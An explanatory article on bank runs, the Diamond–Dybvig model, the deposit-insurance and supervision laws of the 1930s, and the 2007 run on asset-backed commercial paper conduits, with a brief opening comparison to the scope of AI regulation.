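# Bank-run safeguards, the shadow-banking run of 2007–2008 and the parallel with AI oversight

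## Bank runs and the protections built in the 1930s

A bank run happens when many of a bank's short-term lenders withdraw their money at once, each because they expect the others to withdraw. Runs helped to close thousands of American banks between 1930 and 1933, and Congress responded by protecting depositors at chartered banks through insurance, closer supervision and wider access to central-bank loans. The next great run, in 2007 and 2008, mostly hit firms and markets that did the work of banks without bank charters, and so lacked most of those protections. This problem can arise whenever rules apply to one kind of firm and the activity that worried lawmakers grows in another. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) may have the same problem, since many of them apply to today's large developers, to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, or to products when they are released.

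### Liquidity and solvency

A bank's assets are mostly loans and securities, with some cash. Its liabilities are what it owes, chiefly to depositors, and its owners' equity is its assets minus its liabilities. Suppose a bank has $100 million of assets and $90 million of deposits. If borrowers default on $12 million of its loans, the bank owes more than it owns. It is then insolvent, and would remain so even if depositors left their money in the bank.

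The same bank can also get into trouble even if no borrower defaults. Suppose depositors ask for $30 million this afternoon and the bank has $5 million in cash. The rest of its money is in mortgages and business loans that will repay in full over many years but that nobody will buy today at full price. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) defines an asset as illiquid when selling or liquidating it now brings in less than the present value of its future payments. A bank with too many such assets and too many depositors who want their money now is short of liquidity, though still solvent. This distinction is harder to draw in a crisis, because a bank that must sell good loans at a discount takes losses, and enough of those losses will make it insolvent.

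Banks deliberately take on the risk of runs to serve both borrowers, who want money for years, and savers, who want to be able to withdraw theirs at short notice. They fund long-term, hard-to-sell assets with debt that their lenders can withdraw on demand or within days. Economists call this maturity transformation.

### The Diamond–Dybvig model

In 1983 Diamond and Philip Dybvig published what became a standard model of why banks do this and why it leaves them open to runs. Diamond's 2007 article gives a numerical example with 100 investors, each with 1 to invest. An investment of 1 returns 1 if liquidated early and 2 if held. Each investor has a one-in-four chance of needing the money early, so 25 will need it and 75 can wait, but at the outset nobody knows which group they will be in. Nobody else can check afterwards whether an investor really needed the money, which rules out an ordinary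 insurance policy against a sudden need for cash.

An investor acting alone ends up with 1 or with 2. A bank can narrow that gap. It takes in all 100, invests the money, and promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 who need cash withdraw early, the bank liquidates 32 of its assets to pay them. The remaining 68 double to 136, which gives the 75 patient depositors about 1.81 each. The average payout drops from 1.75 to 1.68, but a cautious person accepts that in order to receive more if they need cash early. On Diamond's measure of satisfaction (1 minus 1/c, where c is the amount received), the bank's offer scores 0.391 and investing alone scores 0.375. Under these assumptions, 1.28 is the best promise the bank can make. At the optimum, the late payment divided by the early one equals the square root of the asset's long-run return of 2.

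The bank cannot tell which depositors really need the money. If a fraction f of depositors withdraws early, each depositor who waits receives 2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f), which falls quickly as f rises.

| Early withdrawals | Assets liquidated | Assets left to double | Paid to each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 | 68 | 1.81 |
| 50 | 64 | 36 | 1.44 |
| 60 | 76.8 | 23.2 | 1.16 |
| 70 | 89.6 | 10.4 | 0.69 |
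| 79 | 100 (the bank owes 101.12) | 0 | 0 |

When 56.25% of depositors withdraw, those who wait and those who leave each receive 1.28. A patient depositor who expects a larger share to withdraw does better by withdrawing too. The model therefore has two equilibria, situations in which nobody gains by changing course alone. In one, 25 people withdraw and everyone receives what the bank promised. In the other, all 100 try to withdraw and the bank fails, although it made no bad investment. Such a panic may be irrational for the group but, as Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* puts it, entirely rational for each person in it.

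Small doubts do not start a run. A patient depositor who expects 27% of depositors to withdraw will leave their money in the bank. A run needs an event that nearly everyone sees and knows others have seen, such as a newspaper report that the bank is doing badly. Even a depositor who knows the report is false may still withdraw, reasonably guessing that others will believe it. Diamond adds that a bank benefits from a large lobby, because passers-by may mistake a queue in the street for a run.

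### Insurance and moral hazard

One old remedy is for the bank to stop paying out, as American banks regularly did before deposit insurance. If the bank credibly commits to serving only the first 25 people who ask, patient depositors know that the remaining 68 assets will double in value, so they have no reason to withdraw early. This works when the bank knows how many people need cash. When that number varies, a cap set too low denies cash to some people who need it.

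Insurance avoids this cost. Without a guarantee, a patient depositor who believes that the other 99 will all withdraw must withdraw as well. If she is guaranteed 1.81 for waiting, whatever the others do, she waits, and so does every other patient depositor. Expecting a run then no longer causes one, and in the model the insurer never has to pay. Diamond argues that a government can make this promise more credibly than a private insurer because it can tax. A private fund might itself fail in a general run, or have to hold so much cash in reserve that banks could no longer do their useful work. Central bank loans can also spare a bank from selling assets at a loss, but officials decide on them case by case, whereas an insurance law commits the government in advance.

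Deposit insurance also encourages banks to take more risk. Insured depositors no longer lose anything if their bank is reckless, so they stop checking, and the bank can raise money for risky loans as cheaply as for safe ones. Its owners keep the gains if the loans pay off, while the insurer bears most of the losses if they do not. Economists use the term moral hazard for this tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the cost. Someone other than the depositors therefore has to monitor the risks banks take.

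Six American states ran insurance schemes for bank notes or deposits at various times between 1829 and 1866, according to *A Brief History of Deposit Insurance in the United States* (1998). Its publisher, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), is the agency that has insured deposits since 1934. New York collected a fund from its banks, but by 1842 eleven of them had failed within three years, putting the fund's own solvency in doubt. In Indiana, which had no fund, participating banks guaranteed one another's debts, sat on the board that supervised them all, and could shut a member for mismanagement. None of them failed in 30 years, which the FDIC attributes mainly to the supervision. A later group of state schemes fared worse. All of them were insolvent or inoperative by 1929, according to Bradley, Curry and colleagues (2000) in *FDIC Banking Review*, and opponents of a federal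 scheme cited that record in 1933.

### The panics of 1930–1933

More than 600 American banks a year failed between 1921 and 1929. Most were small and rural, and many observers thought the system healthier without them. They gave up that view at the end of 1930, when a wave of failures led depositors in many places to try to turn their deposits into cash. Banks called in credit and sold assets to meet the demand, which pushed down asset prices and weakened other banks. In December the Bank of United States in New York became the largest commercial bank to have failed up to that time. It was a private bank, but its name led many people to think that the government backed it.

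The FDIC counts 1,350 bank suspensions in 1930, 2,293 in 1931, 1,453 in 1932 and about 4,000 in 1933. Depositors lost more than $1.3 billion over those four years. The Federal Reserve, founded in 1913 partly to prevent such panics, did little. Its officials tended to blame bad management, and they felt no responsibility for most of the banks that failed in 1930 because those banks were not members of the Federal Reserve System. In 1932 a new federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, began lending to weak banks, and that summer Congress ordered it to publish the borrowers' names. Depositors assumed the listed banks were failing and rushed to withdraw their money, much as Diamond's newspaper example would predict, and many banks then stopped applying for the loans. By 4 March 1933 every state had closed its banks or restricted withdrawals, and President Franklin Roosevelt declared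 a national bank holiday two days later.

How closely these events fit the model is debatable. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Diamond and Dybvig drew more on myths about American banking than on its history. It cites Barrie Wigmore, who argued that the 1933 panic was a run on the dollar, in which people who expected Roosevelt to devalue emptied accounts at banks they thought sound in order to get gold. The FDIC's own history partly supports this, reporting rumours of devaluation and heavy conversion of deposits into gold by both Americans and foreigners. Deposit insurance pays in dollars, so it could not have calmed fears about the dollar itself. The objection is weaker for 1930 and 1931, when the public mostly wanted currency.

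A government guarantee reassured savers in those years. The post office ran savings banks that had one, with a ceiling of $2,500 per account. Bradley and colleagues report that time deposits there rose by nearly 400% between March 1929 and the end of 1931, while deposits at ordinary banks fell by almost 20%.

### The laws of 1933 to 1935

Members of Congress had made at least 149 proposals for deposit insurance over the preceding 57 years, and none had become law. Roosevelt opposed the idea, as did the large banks, which expected to pay for the failures of small ones. The president of the American Bankers Association called it "unsound, unscientific and dangerous". Representative Henry Steagall of Alabama insisted on it with small rural banks in mind, and the public overwhelmingly supported him. The Banking Act of 1933, often called the Glass–Steagall Act, created the FDIC that June. Coverage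 began on 1 January 1934 at $2,500 per depositor and doubled to $5,000 in July. The Banking Act of 1935 made the scheme permanent and charged every insured bank a flat premium of one-twelfth of 1% of its deposits.

Deposit insurance also extended federal examination to more banks. In the last three months of 1933 the FDIC inspected almost 8,000 state-chartered banks outside the Federal Reserve System. It approved 83% of the applicants and rejected 12%, with a few cases still undecided at the end of the year. It then pressed the weaker banks it had admitted to raise their capital to 10% of deposits, and much of the new money came from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation. Under the 1935 act it could withdraw insurance from a bank that persisted in unsound practices. The history published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, describes the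 arrangement as an important step towards consistent supervision, because state banks that chose insurance now answered to federal as well as state examiners.

Congress also expanded the Federal Reserve's powers as a lender of last resort, a central bank that lends against good collateral to institutions facing withdrawals. Laws passed in 1932 and 1933 let it lend to its member banks against a broader range of assets. Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang (2023) recount in *Fenceposts Without a Fence* that a 1932 clause, section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, also allowed loans to "any individual, partnership, or corporation", but only against short-term paper tied to the production of goods. The Federal Reserve Board then wrote regulations that excluded non-member banks. Those banks gained access in March 1933, against the Board's wishes and for a limited period.

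The 1933 act also banned interest on demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and had the Federal Reserve cap rates on savings and time deposits under Regulation Q. Many people at the time blamed the crash on banks that had bid against one another for deposits and then bought bad securities to cover the cost. Deposit insurance made this worry more pressing, since a risky bank could now bid for deposits from customers who no longer feared loss. Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) notes that historians have doubted this explanation, pointing to laws against branching, which left most banks small and undiversified, and to the many banks that had stayed out of the Federal Reserve System and could not borrow from it. The caps had little effect at first. In 1936 a bank could pay up to 2.5% on savings, while Treasury bills yielded less than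 0.25%.

The other restraint was the separation of commercial from investment banking. Firms that took deposits and made loans could no longer underwrite or deal in securities, except government bonds, and securities firms could no longer share owners or directors with deposit-taking banks. According to Maues's *Banking Act of 1933 (Glass-Steagall)*, Senator Carter Glass wanted bank credit to go to industry, commerce and farming instead of speculation. The separation took up only four sections of a much longer law, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Glass–Steagall Act* points out, and was far less controversial in 1933 than deposit insurance. Congress repealed the limits on affiliation between banks and securities firms in 1999.

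### Did the protections work?

Bank failures fell so sharply that most opponents of insurance changed their minds within two years.

| Period | Bank failures |
|---|---|
| 1921–1929 | more than 600 a year |
| 1930–1933 | about 9,100 in all |
| 1934 | 9 insured banks, 52 uninsured |
| 1934–1941 | 370 insured banks |
| 1943–1974 | fewer than 10 insured banks a year |
| 1982–1991 | more than 1,400 insured banks |

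Deposit insurance was not the only reason few banks failed after 1933. The FDIC's annual report for 1934 also credited government aid for weak banks, the elimination of weak banks in 1933 and a recovering economy, and warned that the low failure rate would not last. Confidence had also begun to return before anyone was insured. In the second half of March 1933, after Roosevelt promised that only sound banks would reopen, the public returned about $600 million in currency to the banks. During the Second World War, banks bought so many government bonds that these made up 57% of their assets by the end of 1945, and bankers who remembered the Depression lent cautiously for another fifteen years. By 1963 Wright Patman, chairman of the House banking committee, was saying "I think we should have more bank failures" because he thought bankers had become too cautious.

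The claim that deposit insurance stopped panics by ordinary depositors is better supported than the claim that it stopped bank failures. More than 1,400 insured banks failed between 1982 and 1991, over 500 of them in Texas, and by the end of 1991 the FDIC's bank fund was $7 billion in deficit. Yet this banking crisis, the country's worst since the 1930s, did not lead to another national bank holiday.

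That decade also tested the objection that insurance encourages risk. Congress had raised the insured limit modestly, to $10,000 in 1950, $15,000 in 1966, $20,000 in 1969 and $40,000 in 1974. In 1980 it raised the limit to $100,000, despite the FDIC's reservations. It did so because high interest rates were drawing large deposits away from banks and from savings and loan associations, which were insured mortgage lenders, rather than to keep up with inflation. The new limit helped these institutions keep the money. (The limit has been $250,000 since 2008, when Congress raised it as a crisis measure.) The savings and loans had their own insurer, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation. It had a deficit of $75 billion at the end of 1988, according to *Closing Troubled Financial Institutions* (1990), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, and Congress abolished it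 the next year. Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* notes that published estimates of the whole cost ranged from under $100 billion to $500 billion. Ely's *Savings and Loan Crisis* puts the direct cost to taxpayers at $124 billion by the end of 2004, and says healthy institutions paid roughly another $30 billion.

Moral hazard probably did not start the trouble. A lender that holds old fixed-rate mortgages and must pay depositors rising rates will lose money with or without insurance, and falling oil, farm and property prices ruined many careful borrowers. Insurance mattered more once lenders were failing. Insured depositors had no reason to leave, as uninsured ones would have, so a failing lender could go on raising money, and owners with little equity left to lose had a strong incentive to gamble on a recovery. The record of commercial banks in the same years is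 consistent with this account but does not prove it. Banks that failed had mostly not been short of capital in the years before their regional recessions, but they had lent more heavily than the survivors, especially on commercial property. Of banks chartered in the 1980s, 16.2% had failed by the end of 1994, compared with 7.6% of older banks, though inexperience could explain the difference as well as insurance could.

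Congress kept deposit insurance but concluded that supervision and pricing had been too lax. A 1991 law required premiums to rise with a bank's risk, replacing the flat rate banks had paid since 1935. It also required regulators to act in stages as a bank's capital fell, and to close the bank within about 90 days if its capital dropped below 2% of assets and stayed there.

### The regulatory perimeter

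Every part of this package applied to only some institutions. The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary that determines which firms, products or activities a set of rules covers. Di Lucido and colleagues write that the perimeter around American banking consists of a grant of privileges, usually through a charter, and the conditions attached to them. A firm outside the perimeter doesn't receive the privileges and isn't bound by the conditions.

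Firms have long found it profitable to operate just outside banking regulation. In the early 1900s New York's trust companies, which originally looked after property for others, took deposits much as banks did, but under lighter rules. By 1907 trust companies held roughly as many assets as all the national banks combined. That October, rumours about a failed attempt to corner a copper company's shares set off a run on the Knickerbocker Trust Company. Deposits at the trusts collapsed while those at banks held steady, and the financier J. P. Morgan had to organise a rescue because no public body could.

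The laws of the 1930s extended regulation to more financial firms and divided them into two groups. Banks had deposit insurance and access to emergency loans. Securities firms faced rules on their conduct but had no insurance and no regular access to Federal Reserve loans. Congress also defined the two groups differently. Securities law applied to anyone who carried on certain activities, whatever they called themselves. Banking law mostly went by legal form, so a bank was, in effect, any firm already chartered as one.

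Even a definition based on activity could fail if it was too narrow. From 1970, the law on bank holding companies, the firms that own banks, counted an institution as a bank only if it both took demand deposits and made commercial loans. In 1980 Gulf and Western, a conglomerate that sold car parts and sugar, won approval to buy a national bank that had given up its commercial loans. The Federal Reserve ruled that the institution was no longer a bank under this law and that its owner was not a bank holding company. Hundreds of similar applications followed.

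The protections of the 1930s were designed for a particular kind of run, in which households and small businesses withdrew their deposits from a chartered bank. Their savings fitted under the guarantee's limit of a few thousand dollars. The bank was open to examiners and, if it was a member of the Federal Reserve System, could borrow from the Federal Reserve. A company treasurer with $50 million to place overnight got almost nothing from the guarantee and had good reason to look for somewhere else that seemed safe. But the arithmetic of the 100 depositors applies to any borrower that holds assets it can't sell quickly against debts it may have to repay quickly, whatever the law calls the borrower or the debt. It applies at least as well when the lenders are professionals who watch one another closely.

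Some of that borrowing had moved out of banks by the 1970s, when market interest rates rose well above the Regulation Q caps and savers turned to money market funds, which paid more but were uninsured. By 2007, according to Chicago Booth, a remarkable amount of the work of turning illiquid assets into money-like claims was happening outside commercial banks.

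## Bank-like borrowing outside the protections and the commercial paper run of 2007

In 2007 the limit on deposit insurance was still $100,000 for each depositor at each bank. A company with $1 billion in cash would have needed accounts at 10,000 banks to insure all of it, more than the United States had. If it had left the whole sum at one bank, it would have been a large unsecured lender to that bank and could have lost much of the money if the bank failed.

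Companies, pension funds and asset managers hold large sums of this kind, which economists call institutional cash pools. *Institutional Cash Pools and the Triffin Dilemma of the U.S. Banking System* (Pozsar, 2011) traces the rise of shadow banking to them. The managers of these pools wanted to limit their unsecured exposure to banks, so their next choice was short-term debt with a government guarantee, such as Treasury bills, but there was not enough of it. Only about $940 billion of Treasury bills were outstanding in July 2007 (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013, *Securitization without risk transfer*), and foreign central banks wanted them too.

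Private borrowers filled the gap with debt that looked almost as safe. This included commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies and financial firms sell directly to investors, and repo, a short-term loan in which the borrower sells securities and agrees to buy them back at a set price. Cash managers also bought shares in money market funds, which are mutual funds that hold short-term debt and let investors redeem daily. None of these had deposit insurance.

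### What shadow banking means

Paul McCulley, an economist at the investment firm PIMCO, coined the term "shadow banking system" in August 2007 at the Federal Reserve's annual symposium in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He later explained in PIMCO's *The Shadow Banking System and Hyman Minsky's Economic Journey* that the term referred to unregulated firms that fund themselves with uninsured short-term debt, whether or not a real bank has promised to support them.

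*Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, defined shadow banks as intermediaries that transform maturity, credit and liquidity without access to central-bank loans or public guarantees. Credit transformation means turning riskier loans into a safer claim, and liquidity transformation means turning assets that are hard to sell into a claim that is easy to cash.

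McCulley's word "unregulated" fits some of these firms better than others. Adrian and Ashcraft point out in *Shadow banking*, a review of the research, that much of the activity was closely tied to regulated banks and insurers. The commercial paper vehicles that suffered the run of August 2007 mostly belonged to large commercial banks, whose supervisors had written rules about the vehicles three years earlier.

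### From a mortgage to a money market fund

An ordinary bank makes a mortgage loan, keeps it, and funds it with deposits. Shadow banking split this work among several firms. A lender made the mortgage, often using borrowed money, and held it for a few weeks until it had enough loans to sell as a group. In a process called securitisation, it then sold them to a separate legal entity, which paid for them by issuing securities to investors. The investors received the borrowers' monthly payments.

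The securities usually came in layers, or tranches. Suppose an entity holds $1 billion of mortgages and issues $800 million of senior securities and $200 million of junior ones. Payments go to the senior investors first, so the junior investors absorb the first $200 million of losses. Rating agencies gave many senior tranches their highest grade, AAA, even when the mortgages were subprime, or made to borrowers with weak credit records.

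Another vehicle might then buy the senior securities and pay for them by selling commercial paper due within a month. A money market fund bought the paper, and a company treasurer bought shares in the fund. The treasurer could ask for the money back the next day, even though the homeowner at the other end of the chain had up to 30 years to repay.

Estimates of this system's size depend heavily on what they include. Pozsar and colleagues put its gross liabilities at nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, compared with about $14 trillion for traditional banks. They counted mortgage-backed and other asset-backed securities, the debts of the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, repo, commercial paper and money market fund shares. The gross figure counts some loans more than once. A mortgage can be counted in a mortgage security, again in the commercial paper that funds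 the security, and again in the shares of the fund that holds the paper. The figure also includes long-term bonds, whose holders cannot run because they cannot demand early repayment.

The amount of short-term claims is more useful for judging the danger of a run. In *Shadow Banking*, Pozsar (2014) estimated that the system's money and money-like claims peaked at $8 trillion in 2008. Acharya and colleagues put repo borrowing by securities dealers at $2.5 trillion in July 2007, asset-backed commercial paper at $1.3 trillion, other commercial paper from financial firms at $0.8 trillion and securities lending at $0.6 trillion.

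### How a commercial paper conduit worked

Asset-backed commercial paper is short-term debt issued by an off-balance-sheet vehicle, called a conduit, to fund loans or securities. A bank or other financial firm, the sponsor, sets up the conduit and decides what it buys. Conduits typically bought assets that matured in three to five years and funded them with paper due in 30 days or less. A conduit with $10 billion of assets therefore had to borrow the $10 billion again roughly once a month.

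Many conduits did fairly ordinary business. Covitz, Liang and Suarez found in *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (2009) that about 45% of the American market in July 2007 belonged to "multi-seller" programmes, which bought customer invoices and loans from many companies. Other programmes funded a single lender's credit-card debts, car loans or mortgages. Securities arbitrage programmes, about 13% of the market, bought highly rated long-term securities that the sponsoring bank could have held itself. They existed largely because the bank needed less capital if the programme held the securities instead.

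Investors in this commercial paper relied on the sponsor as well as the assets. Almost every sponsor gave some guarantee of repayment, and Acharya and colleagues sorted these guarantees into four types. Their totals include paper in dollars, euros and other currencies.

| Guarantee | What it promised investors | Paper outstanding, July 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Repayment whatever happened to the assets | $204 billion |
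| Liquidity | Repayment unless the assets were already in default | $844 billion |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $243 billion |
| Structured investment vehicle (SIV) | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also issued longer-term debt without a guarantee | $104 billion |

A liquidity guarantee was supposed to cover only a shortage of cash, leaving investors to bear the loss if the assets went bad. In practice the sponsor bore it, because the contracts defined default by slow-moving measures, such as a downgrade below investment grade or a set share of borrowers falling behind on payments. The paper outstanding had a median of 28 days left to run, so an investor who heard bad news could wait for it to mature and collect full payment from the bank before the assets officially defaulted.

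### The 2004 capital rule

Bank regulators treated the two guarantees very differently. A bank's capital is mostly its owners' money, which absorbs losses before its lenders lose anything. American banks needed capital equal to about 8% of their risk-weighted assets, in which an ordinary corporate loan counted at 100% of its value and a security rated AAA at 20%.

A bank that held $10 billion of fully weighted assets on its balance sheet needed capital of 8%, or $800 million. It needed the same amount if it put the assets in a conduit and gave a credit guarantee. But if it gave a liquidity guarantee lasting a year or less, a rule of July 2004 let it count only 10% of the amount guaranteed, or $1 billion, so it needed $80 million of capital.

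| Treatment of $10 billion of assets | Capital if fully weighted | Capital if rated AAA |
|---|---|---|
| On the balance sheet, or under a credit guarantee | $800 million | $160 million |
| Short-term liquidity guarantee, before the 2004 rule | $0 | $0 |
| Short-term liquidity guarantee, as regulators first proposed (20% counted) | $160 million | $32 million |
| Short-term liquidity guarantee, final rule (10% counted) | $80 million | $16 million |

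Sponsors often gave a small credit guarantee as well, which raised the capital they needed. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004) includes the example of a bank that covers the first 10% of losses and provides liquidity for the whole programme. On $10 billion of fully weighted assets, the bank would need $80 million of capital for the credit guarantee and $72 million for the remaining $9 billion. The total of $152 million is less than a fifth of the capital charge for holding the assets directly.

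The rule was a response to a change in accounting. The energy company Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles before it collapsed in 2001. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting standards, told companies to bring such vehicles onto their balance sheets if they bore most of the risks or received most of the rewards. For banks, the change would have raised the capital requirement on conduit assets from nothing to the full amount. The four federal banking agencies temporarily exempted banks from this increase and then made the exemption permanent, as the Federal Reserve Board (2004) announced on 20 July.

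So the rule made banks hold more capital against liquidity guarantees than before, but far less than the accounting change would have required. The agencies reasoned that sponsors' risks were limited, because their exposure was usually confined to the guarantees and the companies selling assets to a conduit often absorbed some losses. But they ended the zero charge because they recognised that a bank might have to buy a conduit's assets at the first sign of trouble. Of the 13 comment letters, seven called the proposed 20% factor too high, and six of those suggested 5% to 10%. Some in the industry wanted 7%, according to Asset Securitization Report's *Eligible liquidity to draw 10% risk weight in final rules*. The agencies settled on 10%, which they said was closer to the capital that banks themselves set aside for these guarantees.

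They also tried to stop banks from using liquidity guarantees to cover bad credit. To qualify for the lower charge, a guarantee generally could not pay for assets 90 days or more overdue, or for rated securities that had fallen below investment grade. This did not solve the timing problem, because most investors in the paper could leave well within 90 days.

The leverage ratio, a second capital requirement, might have limited the growth of conduits. It compares capital with total assets and ignores risk weights, and the 2004 rule left consolidated conduit assets in that total. But banks avoided consolidating them. The accounting test depended on a conduit's expected loss, which was tiny because past defaults had been rare. A bank could sell an outside investor notes that bore this expected loss and take the whole conduit off its balance sheet, while keeping the risk of any larger loss. By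 one industry estimate, these notes came to 0.1% of conduit assets, or $10 million for a $10 billion conduit. Acharya and colleagues report that most large American banks did this. Citibank kept less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

From the few figures that banks published, Acharya and colleagues estimate that a conduit earned its sponsor only about 0.1% of assets a year, or $10 million on $10 billion. They put the extra cost of funding with owners' money at 5% a year. On these assumptions, a sponsor subject to the full capital requirement of $800 million would have lost money every year, because that capital would have cost $40 million a year, four times what the conduit earned. Capital of $80 million would have cost $4 million.

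### August 2007

Asset-backed commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, when it was the largest money market instrument in the United States. Investors treated it as nearly risk-free. In the first seven months of 2007, conduits borrowed overnight at rates averaging only 2 to 6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) above the Federal Reserve's target rate for overnight loans between banks.

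Subprime borrowers had been missing payments in growing numbers all year. On 6 August American Home Mortgage, a nonbank lender, filed for bankruptcy. Its conduit, Broadhollow, used its right to delay repayment, leaving investors with paper that paid well below the new market rate. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three of its funds because it could no longer value their American mortgage securities. It blamed a "complete evaporation of liquidity" in parts of the securitisation market.

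The premium on overnight asset-backed paper rose from 10 to 150 basis points within a day. The European Central Bank supplied banks with $130 billion that Thursday and another $84 billion on Friday, when the Federal Reserve also promised to provide reserves. The rate on overnight paper in the United States still rose above 6%. The following Tuesday the trouble reached the Canadian market, where some banks reportedly refused to lend to conduits under guarantees narrower than American ones.

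Lenders withdrew by declining to buy new paper when the old paper matured, so no queues formed. The lenders who stayed wanted shorter terms, and the share of new paper due in less than 10 days rose from 66% before August to 82% in August and September. A conduit that borrows for half as long must refinance twice as much each day, so each lender who protected itself with a shorter term made the conduit more vulnerable to a run.

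American asset-backed paper shrank by about $190 billion in August and by another $160 billion by the end of the year, a fall of nearly 30%. These are the figures of Covitz and colleagues. Acharya and colleagues, using Federal Reserve data, show a larger fall, from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. (Economists dispute whether repo, the subject of the next section, contracted as sharply.)

The damage spread to banks through their guarantees. A bank that might have to buy back billions of dollars of commercial paper held on to its cash and became reluctant to lend to other banks. Conduits had also been important buyers of AAA-rated mortgage securities, and once they stopped buying, banks found it harder to sell their new mortgages. The banks lost this source of cash just as their guarantees were increasing their need for it.

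### Which programmes suffered runs

Covitz and colleagues studied almost 700,000 sales of commercial paper by about 350 programmes in 2007. They counted a programme as being in a run if more than 10% of its paper came due in a week and it sold no new paper, and the run lasted until it sold some again. This test is strict, since a programme that sold even a small amount at a very high interest rate was not counted as being in a run.

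Fewer than 5% of programmes met the definition of a run in any week before August. More than 100, about a third, met it within weeks of the turmoil starting, and more than 120 did at the end of the year. These programmes rarely recovered. Before August, a programme that had stopped selling paper had a 20% to 50% chance of selling some the next week, but by December that chance was close to zero.

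The measure does not distinguish a conduit that lenders had abandoned from one that chose to borrow elsewhere. But the kinds of conduit that stopped selling paper also had to pay the highest interest rates when they did sell it, which suggests that lenders had abandoned them.

Runs were more likely at programmes with likely mortgage losses or a weak guarantee. Programmes that held one lender's mortgages shrank from $23 billion to $2 billion between July and December. SIV paper fell by about 80%, while multi-seller programmes, which had no subprime exposure, shrank by only about 10%. Programmes that could delay repayment were much more likely to suffer a run, as were the few with lower credit ratings.

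SIVs and securities arbitrage programmes both held about a quarter of their assets in highly rated private mortgage securities, but investors ran on the SIVs and mostly stayed with the arbitrage programmes. The main difference was that sponsoring banks had promised to cover all the paper of the arbitrage programmes, while SIVs planned to raise cash by selling assets. That plan depended on finding buyers for mortgage securities just when SIVs most needed to sell them. The investors who stayed with the arbitrage programmes seem to have trusted the banks more than the assets.

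These differences only partly explain what happened in August and September. Covitz and colleagues estimated each programme's chance of a run from its type, sponsor, rating and right to delay repayment, and found that the particular week also mattered from the week of 9 August until the end of September. During that period, even programmes that would have looked sound in calmer times faced a higher risk of a run. The effect mostly faded from October, when investors again seemed to choose among programmes by their individual risks.

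Runs in those weeks were more common when banks charged one another a higher premium for loans, which fits a fear that banks could not honour all their guarantees at once. Covitz and colleagues think it implausible that private banks could have supported the entire $1.2 trillion market. Runs also became more common after other programmes defaulted or delayed repayment. They did not consistently follow the market price of subprime securities, so general worry about mortgages is a weaker explanation for the market-wide alarm.

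This resembles the bad equilibrium in the Diamond–Dybvig model, in which each depositor withdraws because the others are expected to. But investors also knew little about what they owned. Some conduits treated their holdings as a trade secret, and many investors had relied on ratings. In July 2007 the rating agency Moody's published a report on SIVs subtitled "An Oasis of Calm in the Subprime Maelstrom". A lender who cannot tell good conduits from bad ones may sensibly stop lending to all of them, whatever other lenders do. The published version of the study, *The Evolution of a Financial Crisis* (Covitz, Liang and Suarez, 2013), describes its findings as consistent with this kind of explanation. The two motives probably reinforced each other, and data on when programmes stopped borrowing cannot easily separate them.

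### Who bore the losses

The investors who ran lost very little. Acharya and colleagues followed every conduit that Moody's rated and found that, by the end of 2008, 97.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had been repaid in full or was still being repaid on time. No conduit with a credit or liquidity guarantee defaulted, but conduits defaulted on 7.4% of the paper with extendible guarantees and 16.6% of the SIV paper. Some money market fund managers supported funds that held the weaker paper.

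The banks took most of the losses, though nobody outside them knows exactly how much. Acharya and colleagues had no general data on how far conduit assets fell in value, so they assumed a loss of 5% or 15%. On those assumptions, sponsors lost a total of $68 billion to $204 billion and investors lost about $2 billion to $5 billion. State Street's accounts suggest that the higher rate is possible. The bank reported an after-tax loss of $3.7 billion on $21.8 billion of conduit assets, equivalent to a pre-tax loss of nearly 23%.

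Even at the lower rate of 5%, losses on $10 billion would have been $500 million, more than six times the $80 million of capital the 2004 rule required. At 15%, losses would have been $1.5 billion, more than even the full $800 million requirement. Acharya and colleagues accept that normal capital requirements would not have covered every loss, but argue that such requirements would probably have discouraged banks from setting up the conduits at all.

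This mattered more to banks that sponsored more paper relative to their capital. Citigroup sponsored $92.7 billion of paper at the start of 2007, slightly more than its core capital of $90.9 billion. The Dutch bank ABN Amro sponsored paper worth more than twice its capital. Sachsen Landesbank, a German state-owned bank, had $1.3 billion of capital and sponsored $12.5 billion of paper. It could not honour its guarantees and needed a rescue on 17 August, eight days after the BNP Paribas announcement.

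Between 8 and 10 August, the share price of a bank whose conduits equalled its equity fell about 1.1 percentage points more than that of a similar bank with no conduits, and over all of August the gap was 2.3 points. Acharya and colleagues found no such pattern in any month from January to July, which makes it less likely that banks with conduits were doing worse anyway. The effect was modest, perhaps because investors did not yet know how large the losses would be or which banks had given which guarantees.

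### Did regulation push or did demand pull?

There is good evidence that banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements. The market stopped growing in late 2001, when accountants began to review such vehicles, and resumed growing in late 2004, once banks knew the exemption for conduits was permanent. Paper with liquidity guarantees from conduits sponsored by commercial banks then rose from $500 billion to $900 billion by July 2007, with no similar increase among other kinds of sponsor.

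Comparisons between banks support the same conclusion. Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. They did not sponsor more with credit guarantees, which were nearly identical for investors but saved the bank no capital. If banks had wanted conduits only as investments, both kinds should have followed the same pattern. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for conduit assets as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. This is consistent with the profit calculation, though two countries are a small sample.

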